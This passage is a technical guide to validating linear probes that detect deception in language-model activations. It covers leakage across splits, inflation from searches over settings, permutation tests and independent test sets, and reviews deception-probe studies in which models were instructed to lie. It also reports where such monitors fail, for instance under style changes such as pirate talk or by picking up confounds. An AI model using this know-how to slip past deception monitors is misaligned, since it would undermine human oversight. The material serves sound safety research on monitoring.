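Simulations with pure noise show how the optimism of single cross-validation depends on the number of variables. In one large set of simulations, every sample came from the same distribution and the labels were random, so the true accuracy was 50%. The researchers varied the number of samples from 14 to 118 and the number of variables from 2 to 100, simulating at least 1,000 datasets for each combination. For each dataset, they chose the number of PLS-DA components with the best cross-validated accuracy and recorded that accuracy.

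The bias was largest when the number of variables was about one less than the number of training samples. At that point, fourfold cross-validation gave a mean accuracy of up to 67% for uncorrelated variables and 70% for variables with a correlation of 0.9. Individual runs varied widely, and with 18 samples and 13 variables, some exceeded 90%.

With still more variables, the bias shrank. The chosen number of components peaked at the same point and then fell, and the researchers suggest that the extra variables limit complexity. Another explanation is that choosing among models only helps if they make different predictions. When independent noise variables far outnumber the samples, the samples are all nearly at right angles to each other, and PLS-DA with one component gives almost the same predictions as PLS-DA with many. The developer then has little chance of getting a better score by luck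 when choosing between them.

A probe trained on 300 texts with 4,096-dimensional activations is far beyond the peak, which suggests that choosing the number of components would by itself cause less optimism than in the worst simulated cases. But the simulations stopped at 100 variables, and correlated activations have fewer effective dimensions. A developer can also return to the peak by accident, for example by compressing the activations to 200 principal components before fitting a probe to about 200 texts. This argument also doesn't cover the choice of layer. Probes on different layers use different activations, so their predictions can differ a great deal however many dimensions each layer has.

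The same researchers compared five ways of dividing the samples:

- leave-one-out cross-validation;
- fourfold cross-validation;
- random subsampling, which repeatedly draws 75% of the samples for training and tests on the rest;
- the bootstrap, which draws as many samples as the dataset holds, with replacement, and tests on those it missed;
- bootstrapped Latin partitions, which repeat *k*-fold cross-validation with new folds while keeping the class proportions equal and replicate measurements together.

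They ranked these by the total error of the accuracy estimate, which combines its bias with its variation from run to run. The bootstrap had the lowest total error, followed by Latin partitions, random subsampling, fourfold cross-validation and leave-one-out. In simulations with 50 samples, the bootstrap's bias never exceeded 3 percentage points.

The methods ranked in the same order on real gene measurements from breast cancer patients, where the researchers compared each estimate with accuracy on 100 other patients. The bootstrap also led to the most accurate models and leave-one-out to the least accurate, so a noisy comparison worsened the choice of setting as well as the estimate.

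It is less certain that the bootstrap is the best method for probes, because random subsampling and Latin partitions had less bias when there were many variables relative to samples. All five methods also used the same samples to choose the setting and to report the accuracy, which tends to make the reported accuracy too high. Repeated resampling reduces this bias but doesn't remove its cause. Any of the five methods can be used to choose the setting in the inner loop of a double cross-validation, while the outer loop estimates the accuracy.

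### The unit of splitting

Even double cross-validation fails if related samples end up on both sides of a split. Laboratories often record several spectra from one patient. If some are in the training folds and others in the test fold, a classifier can get the test spectra right by recognising the patient.

*Machine Learning of Raman Spectroscopy Data for Classifying Cancers* (Blake, Gaifulina and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 25 studies that used Raman spectroscopy, which shines a laser at a sample and records how the scattered light changes in wavelength. The median best accuracy was 94.8% in studies that split the data by individual spectrum, 84.4% in those that kept all the spectra from a sample or patient together, and 96.8% in those that didn't state how they split the data. The studies covered different cancers and tasks, so the review did not test these differences statistically. The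 only study that split the same data both ways classified endoscopy biopsies with 93.8% accuracy when split by spectrum and 81.3% when split by patient.

A more recent review, *Shining a light on brain tumors* (Cutfield, Ember and colleagues, 2026), cites this work as finding consistently higher accuracies for splits by spectrum. "Consistently" is slightly too strong, since two of the nine accuracies for splits by sample or patient were above 98%, but the effect is still in the expected direction.

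The drop can leave a classifier performing barely better than chance. In *Handheld Raman spectroscopy for ex vivo molecular assessment of cervical lesions*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded 212 spectra from 74 patients. When they split the data by spectrum, the AUROC for telling invasive cancer from other tissue was 0.774. When they kept each patient's spectra together and used double cross-validation, it fell to 0.519 (chance is 0.5). For high-grade precancerous lesions, it fell from 0.782 to 0.639. The second analysis also chose its settings in an inner loop and combined each patient's spectra into one score, so the change in splitting may not explain the whole drop. Even the lower figures may be slightly optimistic, because the researchers had picked the type of classifier for each task using the full set of patients.

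Trying more models can reintroduce some optimistic bias, even when every split keeps each patient's data together. In *COVID-19 salivary Raman fingerprint*, performance fell substantially when the researchers left out whole patients, and they then compared several more complex classifiers to recover it. Such a search needs an outer cross-validation loop, because the best score among several classifiers is partly due to luck.

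For activation detectors, tokens from one conversation are like spectra from one patient. Neighbouring tokens share most of their context and often have similar activations. If a developer shuffles 50,000 tokens from 100 conversations and holds back a fifth of them for testing, nearly every test token will have close neighbours in the training set. The data should be split by conversation instead. The test set then has 20 independent samples, even though it contains about 10,000 tokens.

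Paraphrases cause the same problem. Before splitting their data, four of the studies that Blake and colleagues reviewed created extra spectra by adding noise to existing ones or combining them, so near-copies of one spectrum could end up on both sides of the split. A developer who asks a language model for five rewordings of each harmful request, or wraps each request in several jailbreaks, should keep all versions of a request in one fold.

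A small calculation shows how much paraphrases can matter. Suppose the labels are random, so the true AUROC is 0.5, and each test text has one paraphrase in the training set with the same label. The activations have *d* independent dimensions of equal variance, each class has *n* training texts, and the activations of a text and its paraphrase have a correlation of *r*. A difference-of-means probe includes the paraphrase in its class mean, which pulls the test text's score towards the right label. The gap between the two classes' mean test scores, in standard deviations, is about

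*D* = *r*√(2*d*/*n*)

With *r* = 0.5, 100 dimensions and 100 texts per class, *D* is 0.71 and the apparent AUROC is 0.69. With 1,000 dimensions, the apparent AUROC rises to 0.94. So high dimension makes this leak worse, even though it limits the optimism from choosing components.

Matched pairs have the opposite effect. Suppose the training data contain an honest and a deceptive answer to each prompt, and a split separates them. The training answer most similar to the test answer then has the opposite label, which pushes the test answer's score in the wrong direction. Under the same assumptions, the apparent AUROC is 0.31 instead of 0.69. A cross-validated AUROC well below 0.5 can therefore indicate that a split has separated pairs. With real data, this effect might also hide a useful signal. Keeping both members of each pair in the same fold, as Cho and colleagues did, avoids the problem.

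Some datasets have several levels, such as tokens within conversations, conversations within system prompts, and system prompts within sources. One of the Raman studies split 113 samples from 60 patients by sample, which may have left some patients on both sides of the split. Camacho's rule is that a test should imitate the intended use. If a detector will monitor agents whose system prompts it has never seen, all conversations with the same system prompt belong in one fold. If every customer uses the same prompt, grouping by conversation is enough.

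### How a search over settings inflates the result

Probe builders have more settings to choose than most chemists do. They can vary the layer, the tokens the probe reads, the pooling method, the prompt template placed around the training texts, the penalty strength and the random seed. Ten layers, four pooling methods, five penalty strengths and ten templates already make 2,000 combinations.

To see what luck alone can do, suppose that none of the combinations has any real ability. The AUROC on a test set with *n*₁ positives and *n*₀ negatives then varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

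√((*n*₁ + *n*₀ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₀))

This is 0.058 for 50 texts per class and 0.018 for 500. If the results for different combinations were independent, the best one would on average reach the following AUROC:

| Combinations tried | 50 texts per class | 500 texts per class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

In practice, the inflation is usually smaller because the combinations are not independent: neighbouring layers and similar penalties give similar scores. It also shrinks when some settings are truly better than the rest, because the best score then depends less on chance. Adding test texts reduces the inflation much more than trying fewer combinations. Trying 10 combinations on 50 texts per class inflates the result more than trying 2,000 on 500 per class.

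A layer that scores better than others may stay better on new data, but there is seldom reason to expect that of a random seed that scores better. The average score over several seeds is therefore more informative than the best one. Logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has only one solution, so the seed matters mainly through how it splits the data.

Searches by hand count as well. A researcher who looks at the test results, changes the template and tests again has tried two combinations, even if the paper describes only one.

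### What 2,000 deception probes showed

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how much several of these settings matter. They showed the model each factual statement twice, once after a system prompt instructing it to be honest and once after a prompt instructing it to be deceptive, and trained a logistic probe to tell the two cases apart. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, leaving text such as "The blue whale is the…", so that the probe would usually not see whether the statement ended truthfully.

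They trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of system prompts, factual statements, tokens and layers, and tested them on examples from three deception datasets. An analysis of variance then divided the differences in AUROC among the four settings:

| Setting | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of system prompts | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
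| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

The pair of system prompts mattered most by far, so developers who use this method should be especially careful to choose it without looking at the test data. The finding that the layer explained little of the variance is less general. On Gemma, the search covered only layers 20, 25 and 31, and a setting can't explain much variance if its options are similar. The choice of layer mattered a great deal in Cho and colleagues' wider search.

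Natarajan and colleagues then fixed the other settings and compared prompt pairs on ten datasets of honest and deceptive responses from Gemma. Some pairs each targeted one of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies, while others varied the wording of a general instruction. A standard pair from earlier work, with instructions to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person, had a mean AUROC of 0.689.

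A single probe chosen for all ten datasets reached 0.721, a gain of 0.032. The probe was chosen on 50 examples from each of three datasets, and those examples were excluded from the evaluation, so the gain is a reasonable estimate for data of this kind. However, the paper lists only 54 examples for one of the three datasets, and it is unclear whether that count includes the 50 used for selection. If it does, four were left for the evaluation.

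When they instead took the best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset, the mean AUROC was 0.797, a gain of 0.108. They call this an oracle analysis because it used each dataset's labels both to pick the probe and to score it. So 0.797 is the highest mean AUROC that any rule for choosing one of the 16 probes per dataset could reach on these examples. A rule that had to choose without the labels would almost certainly score lower.

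Part of the 0.108 is probably luck. With 27 honest and 27 deceptive responses, an AUROC near chance has a standard deviation of about 0.08. If 16 equally good probes had independent errors of that size, the best would appear to beat the average by 0.14. With about 200 responses, the gap would be 0.07. The true inflation must be smaller, because many of the probes gave highly correlated scores, but the standard probe's score was not inflated in this way.

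The largest gain came on a set of lies about well-known facts, and luck can't explain it. The standard probe had an AUROC of 0.374 there, and the best targeted probe had 0.697. This dataset alone contributes 0.032 of the mean gain of 0.108. However, an AUROC of 0.374 means the standard probe tended to rank honest responses as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would have given 0.626, though a developer would need labels to know to reverse them.

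The ceiling applies only to a choice among these 16 probes. Probes trained directly on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Such probes can use anything that separates the classes within a dataset, including confounds, so their scores are little evidence of how well they would detect deception elsewhere.

Natarajan and colleagues ran two further tests to see whether a developer could get some of the larger gain in practice. In one, they split each dataset in half at random, picked the best targeted probe on one half and checked its rank on the other. It came first again in 45% of cases, against 6.25% by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. But for one of the datasets with low scores, the rankings on the two halves correlated at only 0.20. The average AUROC of the chosen probes on the second halves would have been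 more useful than their ranks, because it would have estimated the gain without the inflation that comes from picking and scoring a probe on the same data.

The other test needed no labels to choose a probe. The model produced a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception, with prompts worded differently from those used in training. For each dataset, the probe aimed at that kind of deception was the obvious choice before anyone saw a result. It beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets and ranked among the top three on 8. If each comparison were a coin toss, 12 or more wins would happen about 4% of the time, but the comparisons are not fully independent.

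This is fair evidence that knowing the kind of deception helps. But it doesn't show that a developer could reach the ceiling of 0.797, as the paper suggests one could, because on half the datasets the matched probe was not in the top three. Many probes also did well on some of the datasets, whatever their target. The model had been told to deceive, so the kind of deception was known by design. When a monitor is in use, the kind of deception would be unknown, and someone would have to decide in advance which probe to apply.

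### Cost, and when a held-out set is enough

Double cross-validation multiplies the number of fits. The cervical study by Zhang and colleagues used five outer folds repeated 20 times, with four inner folds repeated five times inside each, which makes 2,000 inner fits for every candidate setting. For precancerous lesions they compared 55 settings, so fitting each one separately would take 110,000 inner fits, plus 100 to refit the chosen models. This is manageable for 63 patients and a small linear model. Camacho's double cross-validations of 20 simulated samples took 1.3 seconds for ordinary PLS and 17 to 26 seconds for versions that also selected variables.

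For probes, most of the computation goes into running the language model, which doesn't have to be repeated for every fold. A developer can compute the activations once, pool them and store the results. With 1,000 texts, 30 layers and 4,096 dimensions, the pooled activations take up about half a gigabyte at four bytes per number. A new prompt template requires another pass through the model, but all folds can share its results. Five outer and five inner folds with 2,000 combinations of settings require about 50,000 small fits. At a tenth of a second each, they would take less than an hour and a half on one processor.

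The alternative is to set aside a test set at the start, choose every setting by single cross-validation on the rest, and use the test set once. An outer loop is unnecessary because the test samples play no part in choosing the settings. However, the developer must be able to spare enough independent samples for the test set. If the true AUROC is 0.90, a test on 25 positive and 25 negative conversations has a standard error of about 0.046, which is too imprecise to tell a good probe from a mediocre one. With 500 of each, the standard error is about 0.010.

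A developer with 100 independent conversations would have to set aside half of them for even an imprecise test, so repeated double cross-validation uses the data better. With 10,000 conversations, the developer can set aside 1,000 with little loss and estimate the performance of the exact probe that will be used. These counts refer to independent conversations or underlying requests, so a developer with 10,000 paraphrases of 100 requests should still use double cross-validation.

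A held-out set loses this advantage if the developer repeatedly uses it to choose between probes, because it then becomes another validation set. Picking the best of ten equally good probes on the larger test set would inflate the AUROC by up to about 0.015.

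## Testing against chance: permutation tests

With few independent samples, a probe can reach a good AUROC by luck, even if the developer made every choice without using the test data. A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce a result at least as good. The developer shuffles the labels many times, repeats the analysis each time, and counts how often the AUROC is at least as high as it was with the real labels.

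The test's null hypothesis is that the labels are unrelated to the activations. If so, the real labelling is one of many equally likely labellings, and its result should not stand out from the others.

### The procedure

1. Choose one statistic, such as the cross-validated AUROC, before looking at any results.
2. Run the complete analysis with the real labels and record the statistic.
3. Shuffle the labels among the independent samples and rerun every step that uses labels, including the choice of layer or variables.
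4. Repeat step 3 *B* times, and let *b* be the number of shuffles that do at least as well as the real labels.
5. Compute *p* = (*b* + 1) / (*B* + 1).

Adding 1 counts the real labelling among the possible ones. Under the null hypothesis, the real result is equally likely to take any rank among the *B* + 1 results, so it is in the top *b* + 1 with probability (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). For the 23 urine samples, none of 2,000 shuffles matched the real result, so *p* is 1/2,001, or about 0.0005.

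Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, found that many genomics programs computed *b*/*B* instead, which can be exactly zero. The error is tiny in a single test but serious across many. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would get a *p* of zero even if none differed between the groups, and no correction for multiple testing would remove them. A developer who used the same formula and number of shuffles to test each of 4,096 activation dimensions should expect about four such zeros.

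With *B* shuffles, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*B* + 1), so 99 shuffles can't give a value below 0.01. Using few shuffles makes a real difference harder to detect but doesn't produce extra false positives. Random shuffles can repeat each other or reproduce the real labelling, which makes the formula slightly too cautious. For two groups of five and 100 shuffles, none as good as the real labelling, Phipson and Smyth calculate an exact *p* of 0.0080, while the formula gives 0.0099. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact when the shuffles are all distinct and exclude the real labelling.

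### Small samples and matched pairs

Four deceptive and four honest conversations allow only 70 labellings, so a computer can try them all, and *p* cannot fall below 1/70. Suppose a developer tests a finished probe on eight such conversations. They form 16 pairs of one deceptive and one honest conversation, so if no two scores are equal, the possible results begin as follows:

| Pairs ranked correctly | AUROC | Labellings at least as good | *p* |
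|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.029 |
| 14 | 0.88 | 4 | 0.057 |
| 13 | 0.81 | 7 | 0.100 |

An AUROC of 0.88 is therefore not significant at the usual 5% level with eight conversations.

The smallest possible *p* doubles to 2/70, or 0.029, if the developer trains the probe on these eight conversations and cross-validates it. Swapping all the labels reverses the retrained probe's direction but leaves the AUROC unchanged, so every labelling has an opposite that does equally well. Phipson and Smyth describe the same effect for two-sided tests with groups of equal size.

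When texts come in matched pairs, such as an attack and its clean twin, the developer should only swap labels within pairs, because each pair contains exactly one positive. Shuffling labels across pairs would compare the result with labellings that the design could never have produced. It also usually hides real differences, because twins resemble each other more than they resemble other texts. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 labellings, so the lowest *p* a finished probe can reach is 1/32, or 0.031. A probe that the developer retrains for every labelling can only reach 2/32, or 0.063, so it needs at least six pairs to pass at the 5% level, however well it works.

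When data come from several sources, a developer can also shuffle the labels separately within each source to test whether the activations are associated with the label beyond what the source alone would predict. If all the harmful prompts come from one dataset and all the harmless ones from another, shuffling within each dataset changes nothing, so *p* is 1 and the test can't distinguish harmfulness from other differences between the datasets.

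### Shuffling conversations instead of tokens

A permutation test assumes that the shuffled items are independent, but tokens from the same conversation are not, so shuffling them individually can give a very small *p* even when the probe detects nothing.

Suppose a developer tests a finished probe on ten conversations of 500 tokens each, half of them labelled deceptive. The probe's scores have nothing to do with deception, but they vary a little with topic and writing style, so tokens from one conversation tend to score alike. Let *ρ* be the share of the variance in token scores that lies between conversations, and *m* the number of tokens in each. By chance alone, the difference between the two classes' mean scores varies

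√(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

times as much as it does when the developer shuffles tokens. Shuffled tokens put both labels into every conversation, which evens out the differences between conversations.

If *ρ* is only 0.05, the factor is 5.1. A test for higher scores in the deceptive class would then give a *p* below 0.05 about 37% of the time instead of 5%, and a *p* below 0.001 about 27% of the time. Longer conversations raise these rates further. The developer should instead average the scores within each conversation and shuffle the ten conversation labels, which allows 252 labellings.

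In genomics, Phipson and Smyth similarly recommend shuffling samples rather than genes, because the genes in a sample are usually not independent. The units to shuffle are the same ones used to split the data in cross-validation, so all paraphrases of a request should get the same shuffled label.

### Repeating every step that used the labels

Testing only the best of several layers makes the *p*-value too small. If none of 30 layers carried any information and their results were independent, at least one would reach a *p* below 0.05 in 79% of cases. The figure is lower for real layers, whose results are correlated, but it can still be far above 5%. The remedy is to recompute the AUROC at all 30 layers after every shuffle, record the highest, and compare the real maximum with these shuffled maxima.

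Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026), in *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces*, measured how often a permutation test gives false positives when variable selection isn't repeated within it. They used word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and people's ratings of how pleasant each word is. They shuffled the ratings to remove any real link, kept the 10% of variables that best matched the shuffled ratings, and ran a permutation test on only those variables. At the 5% level, the test wrongly found a link in 99.6% of datasets at one sample size and 92% at another. When they repeated the selection within the test, the false positive rate was about 5%.

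This mistake is easy to make. *Pharmacometabolomics study identifies circulating spermidine and tryptophan as potential biomarkers* describes a PLS-DA model of how patients responded to cancer drugs. The researchers restricted the model to metabolites that differed significantly between the two groups, then validated it with 1,000 permutations. Unless they repeated the selection after each permutation, pure noise could have looked significant.

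### Choosing the statistic

Any statistic gives a valid test if the developer chooses it in advance, but some detect real differences better than others. Metabolomics researchers compared four of them for PLS-DA, with the classes coded as −1 and +1. Two were the number of misclassifications and the AUROC. The third was

*Q*² = 1 − PRESS / TSS

where PRESS is the sum of squared differences between the codes and their cross-validated predictions, and TSS is the sum of squared differences between the codes and their mean. The fourth, discriminant *Q*², uses the same formula but ignores errors beyond the correct code, such as a prediction of 1.5 for a sample coded +1.

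*Q*² can penalize a correct prediction more than a wrong one. For a sample coded +1, a prediction of 3 is on the correct side of zero but adds 4 to PRESS, while a prediction of −0.5 is on the wrong side and adds only 2.25. With discriminant *Q*², the prediction of 3 adds nothing, but the score still depends on how far the wrong predictions fall from their class codes.

To find out which statistic was most sensitive, the researchers added differences of known size to data from healthy people. In one experiment, they took measurements of 101 lipids in 96 blood samples and added scaled-down versions of the changes seen in a nutrition trial to 48 of the samples. In the other, they added a pesticide's simulated signal to 30 of 60 spectra, at various multiples of its average concentration in blood. They ran double cross-validation with each statistic and compared the result with those from 2,000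 or 3,000 shuffles. The table shows roughly the smallest difference that gave a *p* of 0.05 or less for each statistic.

| Statistic | Lipids: share of the full dietary effect | Spectra: multiple of the average concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Misclassifications | 0.55 | 20 |
| AUROC | 0.55 | 20 |
| Discriminant *Q*² | 0.85 | 35 |
| *Q*² | 1.00 | 40 |

*Q*² needed a difference nearly twice as large as AUROC did. The evidence from the spectra is firmer, because the researchers averaged over ten datasets for each concentration but had only one lipid dataset for each effect size. Larger sets of 200 spectra gave similar results.

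Part of the gap comes from model selection, because the researchers also used each statistic to choose the number of components. They usually chose one to three using the two versions of *Q*², and four to six using AUROC and misclassifications. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the four statistics would compare on the same model. AUROC is still a sensible choice for a probe, since it measures ranking directly and doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

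Researchers sometimes use a fixed cut-off instead of comparing the result with shuffles. In the study of cancer drugs, a model counts as significant if *Q*² exceeds 0.4. No single cut-off can be right for every dataset, because the values expected by chance depend on the number of samples and variables.

### A faster test with repeated half-splits

A permutation test with five-fold cross-validation and 1,000 shuffles takes about 5,000 fits, and more if an inner loop chooses settings. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki propose a cheaper test for partial least squares:

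1. Split the samples at random into two halves.
2. Fit a one-component model to the first half, predict the second half, and compute the correlation *r* between the predictions and the true values.
3. Transform it to *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)), which has a more nearly normal distribution.
4. Repeat this for *J* random splits, usually 50, and compute the mean *z̄* and standard deviation *S* of the results.

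The test statistic is

*t* = *z̄* / (*S*√(1/*J* + *n*₂/*n*₁))

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of training and test samples. The *p*-value comes from a *t* distribution with *J* − 1 degrees of freedom.

Nadeau and Bengio proposed the correction term *n*₂/*n*₁ in 2003. An ordinary *t*-test omits it and treats the 50 splits as independent experiments, although they all reuse the same samples. With equal halves, the correction makes *t* about seven times smaller. Without it, the test detected a link in about 40% of word-embedding datasets that had none.

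The corrected test is an approximation, so Lenartowicz and Plisiecki limit its use to datasets with at least 25 samples and a stable rank of at least 3 after autoscaling. The stable rank of autoscaled data is 1 divided by the first principal component's share of the variance, so that component can hold at most a third of the variance.

Spectra often fail the second condition. In Tecator, a standard set of near-infrared spectra, the first principal component holds 98.6% of the variance, for a stable rank of 1.01. Each half-split then gives almost the same direction, apart from its sign, so all 50 correlations depend mostly on one number, the correlation between the labels and that direction. They no longer vary as the correction assumes.

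In that case, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki recommend an exact permutation test. It keeps the 50 splits fixed, shuffles the labels, and recomputes *z̄* with the same shuffled labels in every split. The *p*-value is again (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1). The table shows each test's false positive rate at the 10% level in data with no link, so the ideal is 10%.

| Data | Samples | Stable rank | Corrected *t*-test | Exact test |
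|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 40 | 17.1 | 8.5% | 10.0% |
| Gasoline spectra | 60 | 1.4 | 7.7% | 9.8% |
| Tecator spectra | 40 | 1.0 | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Simulated noise | 10 | 7.1 | 2.0% | 10.8% |

At the 5% level, the *t*-test was close to correct on both sets of spectra. Breaking the conditions mostly made it too cautious, which reduces its sensitivity but doesn't create false positives. At the 1% level, its false positive rate reached 1.9% on simulated data with one dominant direction, and even some datasets that met both conditions had rates of up to 1.6%. The exact test is therefore safer when a developer needs a strict significance level.

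The exact test also detected more real links than the usual permutation test with *Q*². With 40 samples and a moderately noisy outcome, it found the link in 46% of word-embedding datasets, compared with 34% for *Q*². On the Tecator spectra, the figures were 54% and 33%. *Q*² was the least sensitive of the four statistics in the metabolomics experiment, so a permutation test with a more sensitive one might narrow the gap.

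**Which results carry over to probes.** A difference-of-means probe is PLS-DA with one component, so the method applies to it directly. Lenartowicz and Plisiecki also tried the method with a ridge probe, a linear regression with a penalty on squared weights. The exact test kept its false positive rate near 5%. With 40 words, it again detected more real links than *Q*² did (43% against 28%). The corrected *t*-test worked less well. With 200 words, its false positive rate was 1.6% instead of 5%, so it would miss some weak signals.

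The exact test takes little compute for these probes. With fixed splits and penalty, their weights depend linearly on the labels, so multiplying matrices gives the results for all the shuffles without refitting. On the word embeddings, the exact test took 8 to 15 times as long as the corrected *t*-test, while the permutation test with *Q*² took 115 to 125 times as long. Logistic regression weights don't depend linearly on the labels, so 50 splits and 999 shuffles would require 50,000 fits, which is still manageable with stored activations.

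Lenartowicz and Plisiecki did not run the tests on probes that read a language model's activations. Their closest experiment used word vectors averaged from the activations of XLM-R, an older multilingual model. The corrected *t*-test detected an artificial signal in these vectors about as often as in ordinary embeddings, but they didn't report its false positive rate on them. The exact test requires independent samples but assumes nothing about the shape of the data, so there is less reason to doubt that it would work on activations.

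### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used random labels for a different purpose. They asked whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the activations or memorizes which words are nouns. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it occurs, so a probe can succeed only by recognizing the word and remembering its tag.

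On activations from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between these accuracies *selectivity*, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network. The network's advantage was almost entirely in memorizing. Reducing its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and left its accuracy on the real task almost unchanged.

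Control tasks and permutation tests measure different things. Shuffling the labels in a permutation test removes any link that could carry over from training to test samples, so a sound cross-validation should give chance performance on average. In a control task, the random labels carry over because the same words occur in both the training and the test data, so the result measures how well a probe can exploit that repetition.

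Two later papers criticise what selectivity measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a look-up table with no learned parameters can solve the control task by returning the tag each word had in the training data. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control accuracy fell substantially for three kinds of probe when the activations came from a model with random weights. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, so low selectivity can be partly due to activations that make words easy to identify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents control tasks as a baseline for probes.

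For a deception detector, a control task is most useful as a check for leaks between the training and test sets. The developer can assign each request a random label, give all its paraphrases the same label, and then train and test a probe as usual. If the split keeps all versions of a request in the same set, the probe should perform at chance on average. If it does clearly better over many random labellings, related texts have probably ended up in both sets.

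### What a small p-value means

A small *p*-value is evidence that the labels and activations are associated in the population the samples came from, but it does not measure the strength of that association. With 5,000 texts per class, an AUROC of 0.52 gives a *p* of about 0.0003, but a detector that ranks 52% of pairs correctly is nearly useless. With ten texts per class, an AUROC of 0.70 gives a *p* of about 0.07, so a nonsignificant result is weak evidence that a probe performs at chance.

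A small *p* doesn't mean the reported AUROC is accurate. If an analysis reports the best of 30 layers for both the real and the shuffled labels, this selection inflates both results in the same way. The *p*-value is then valid, but the AUROC is still too high.

A permutation test also doesn't identify what the probe has detected, since a confound is a real association too. For example, in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), four of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, answered factual questions after a system prompt told them either to be honest or to give false answers. Logistic probes used the last token's activation to distinguish the two cases, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for all four models. Results this good would give the smallest possible *p* in a permutation test on any reasonably large sample.

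However, the models sometimes answered correctly even when told to lie. According to a summary of *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, 29% to 41% of the answers labelled deceptive may not have been deceptive. If a probe detected only false answers, it would rank these correct answers no higher than the honest ones, and its AUROC could not exceed about 0.80 to 0.86. The probes did far better, so they must have detected something else, most likely the instruction to lie. Such a signal might still be useful for finding an intention to deceive, but it could also be a trace of the system prompt's wording.

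The same study used shuffled labels as a baseline to count the principal components that carry a significant signal about deception. In the models with 4 and 27 billion parameters, it found none within any single kind of deception. Yet probes that combined five components reached AUROCs of 0.981 and 0.990 on the factual questions, compared with 0.661 and 0.672 for one component. The study's proposed explanation is that many components each carry a signal too weak to pass the threshold. Finding no significant signal in separate components is therefore poor evidence that a probe using all of them will fail.

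The probes were then tested on eight changes of style, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. Their mean AUROC fell to 0.759 on the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, no better than chance, on the 27-billion-parameter one. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean on the other four to 0.979 and 0.983 respectively. Evidently the activations contained a usable signal, but the original training data had been too narrow for the probes to learn it. A permutation test on the original data could not have revealed this failure, because shuffling labels does not add new styles to the data.

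## Testing on independently collected data

A detector can do well in double cross-validation, pass a permutation test and still fail on data from elsewhere, because both methods use only data from the collection used to build the detector. Davies, a consultant in near-infrared spectroscopy, defines an independent validation set as samples "which could not have influenced a calibration" (chemists' term for fitting a model to known samples).

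This definition rules out more than reusing training samples. Davies describes a paper meant to show that spectra could distinguish olive oils from four regions. (Davies changed the product to protect the authors.) The researchers obtained one bottle from each region, recorded 45 spectra of each, and used 25 for training and 20 for testing. No spectrum was in both sets, but a perfect score would only show that the spectra could distinguish the four bottles.

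### Levels of independence

A test set can be independent of the training data in some respects but not others. The table lists five levels of independence and gives a rough counterpart of each for activation detectors.

| What is new | Spectroscopy | Activation detector |
|---|---|---|
| Only the samples | Random hold-out from one collection | New prompts from the same generator |
| The batch | New production batch | New dataset |
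| The origin of the material | New season or supplier | New type of deception |
| The measuring conditions | New instrument | Real traffic |
| The people doing the work | New laboratory | Another team's data |

The order is not strict, since a new season can change a crop more than a new instrument changes its spectrum. The comparison between new instruments and real traffic is also loose, because a new spectrometer measures the same sample differently, whereas real traffic changes the texts themselves, including their length, format and topics. Another team's data is a demanding test because that team will have decided for itself what counts as deception, how to write prompts and how to label answers. A low score may partly reflect a disagreement about labels.

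The right level depends on where the detector will be used. Westad and Marini (2015), in *Validation of chemometric models*, give the example of a model that predicts soil carbon content and is built on samples from ten sites. A random split into 70% for training and 30% for testing puts samples from every site in both sets. If the model is meant for new sites, they recommend building it on seven sites and predicting the other three. Even then, the ten sites may not represent all others. A developer with ten datasets of deceptive text can similarly hold back three whole datasets for testing.

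### Why a random split is internal validation

Held-back samples have the same accidental differences between batches as the training samples, as in the ovarian cancer data, so testing on them can inflate the result.

Suppose a developer has one batch of deceptive texts and one of honest texts. In one dimension of the activations, the classes differ by one standard deviation. In 100 other dimensions they don't really differ, but each batch's mean is shifted at random, typically by 0.3 standard deviations. With enough texts to measure the means precisely, a difference-of-means probe separates held-back texts from these two batches by about

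√(1² + 100 × 2 × 0.3²) = √19 ≈ 4.4

standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.999. A new batch of each class has different random shifts. The expected separation is then only 1/√19, or 0.23 standard deviations, and the typical AUROC is 0.56. In about 29% of such tests, the new shifts push the AUROC below 0.5. Holding back more texts from the original batches would only measure the 0.999 more precisely.

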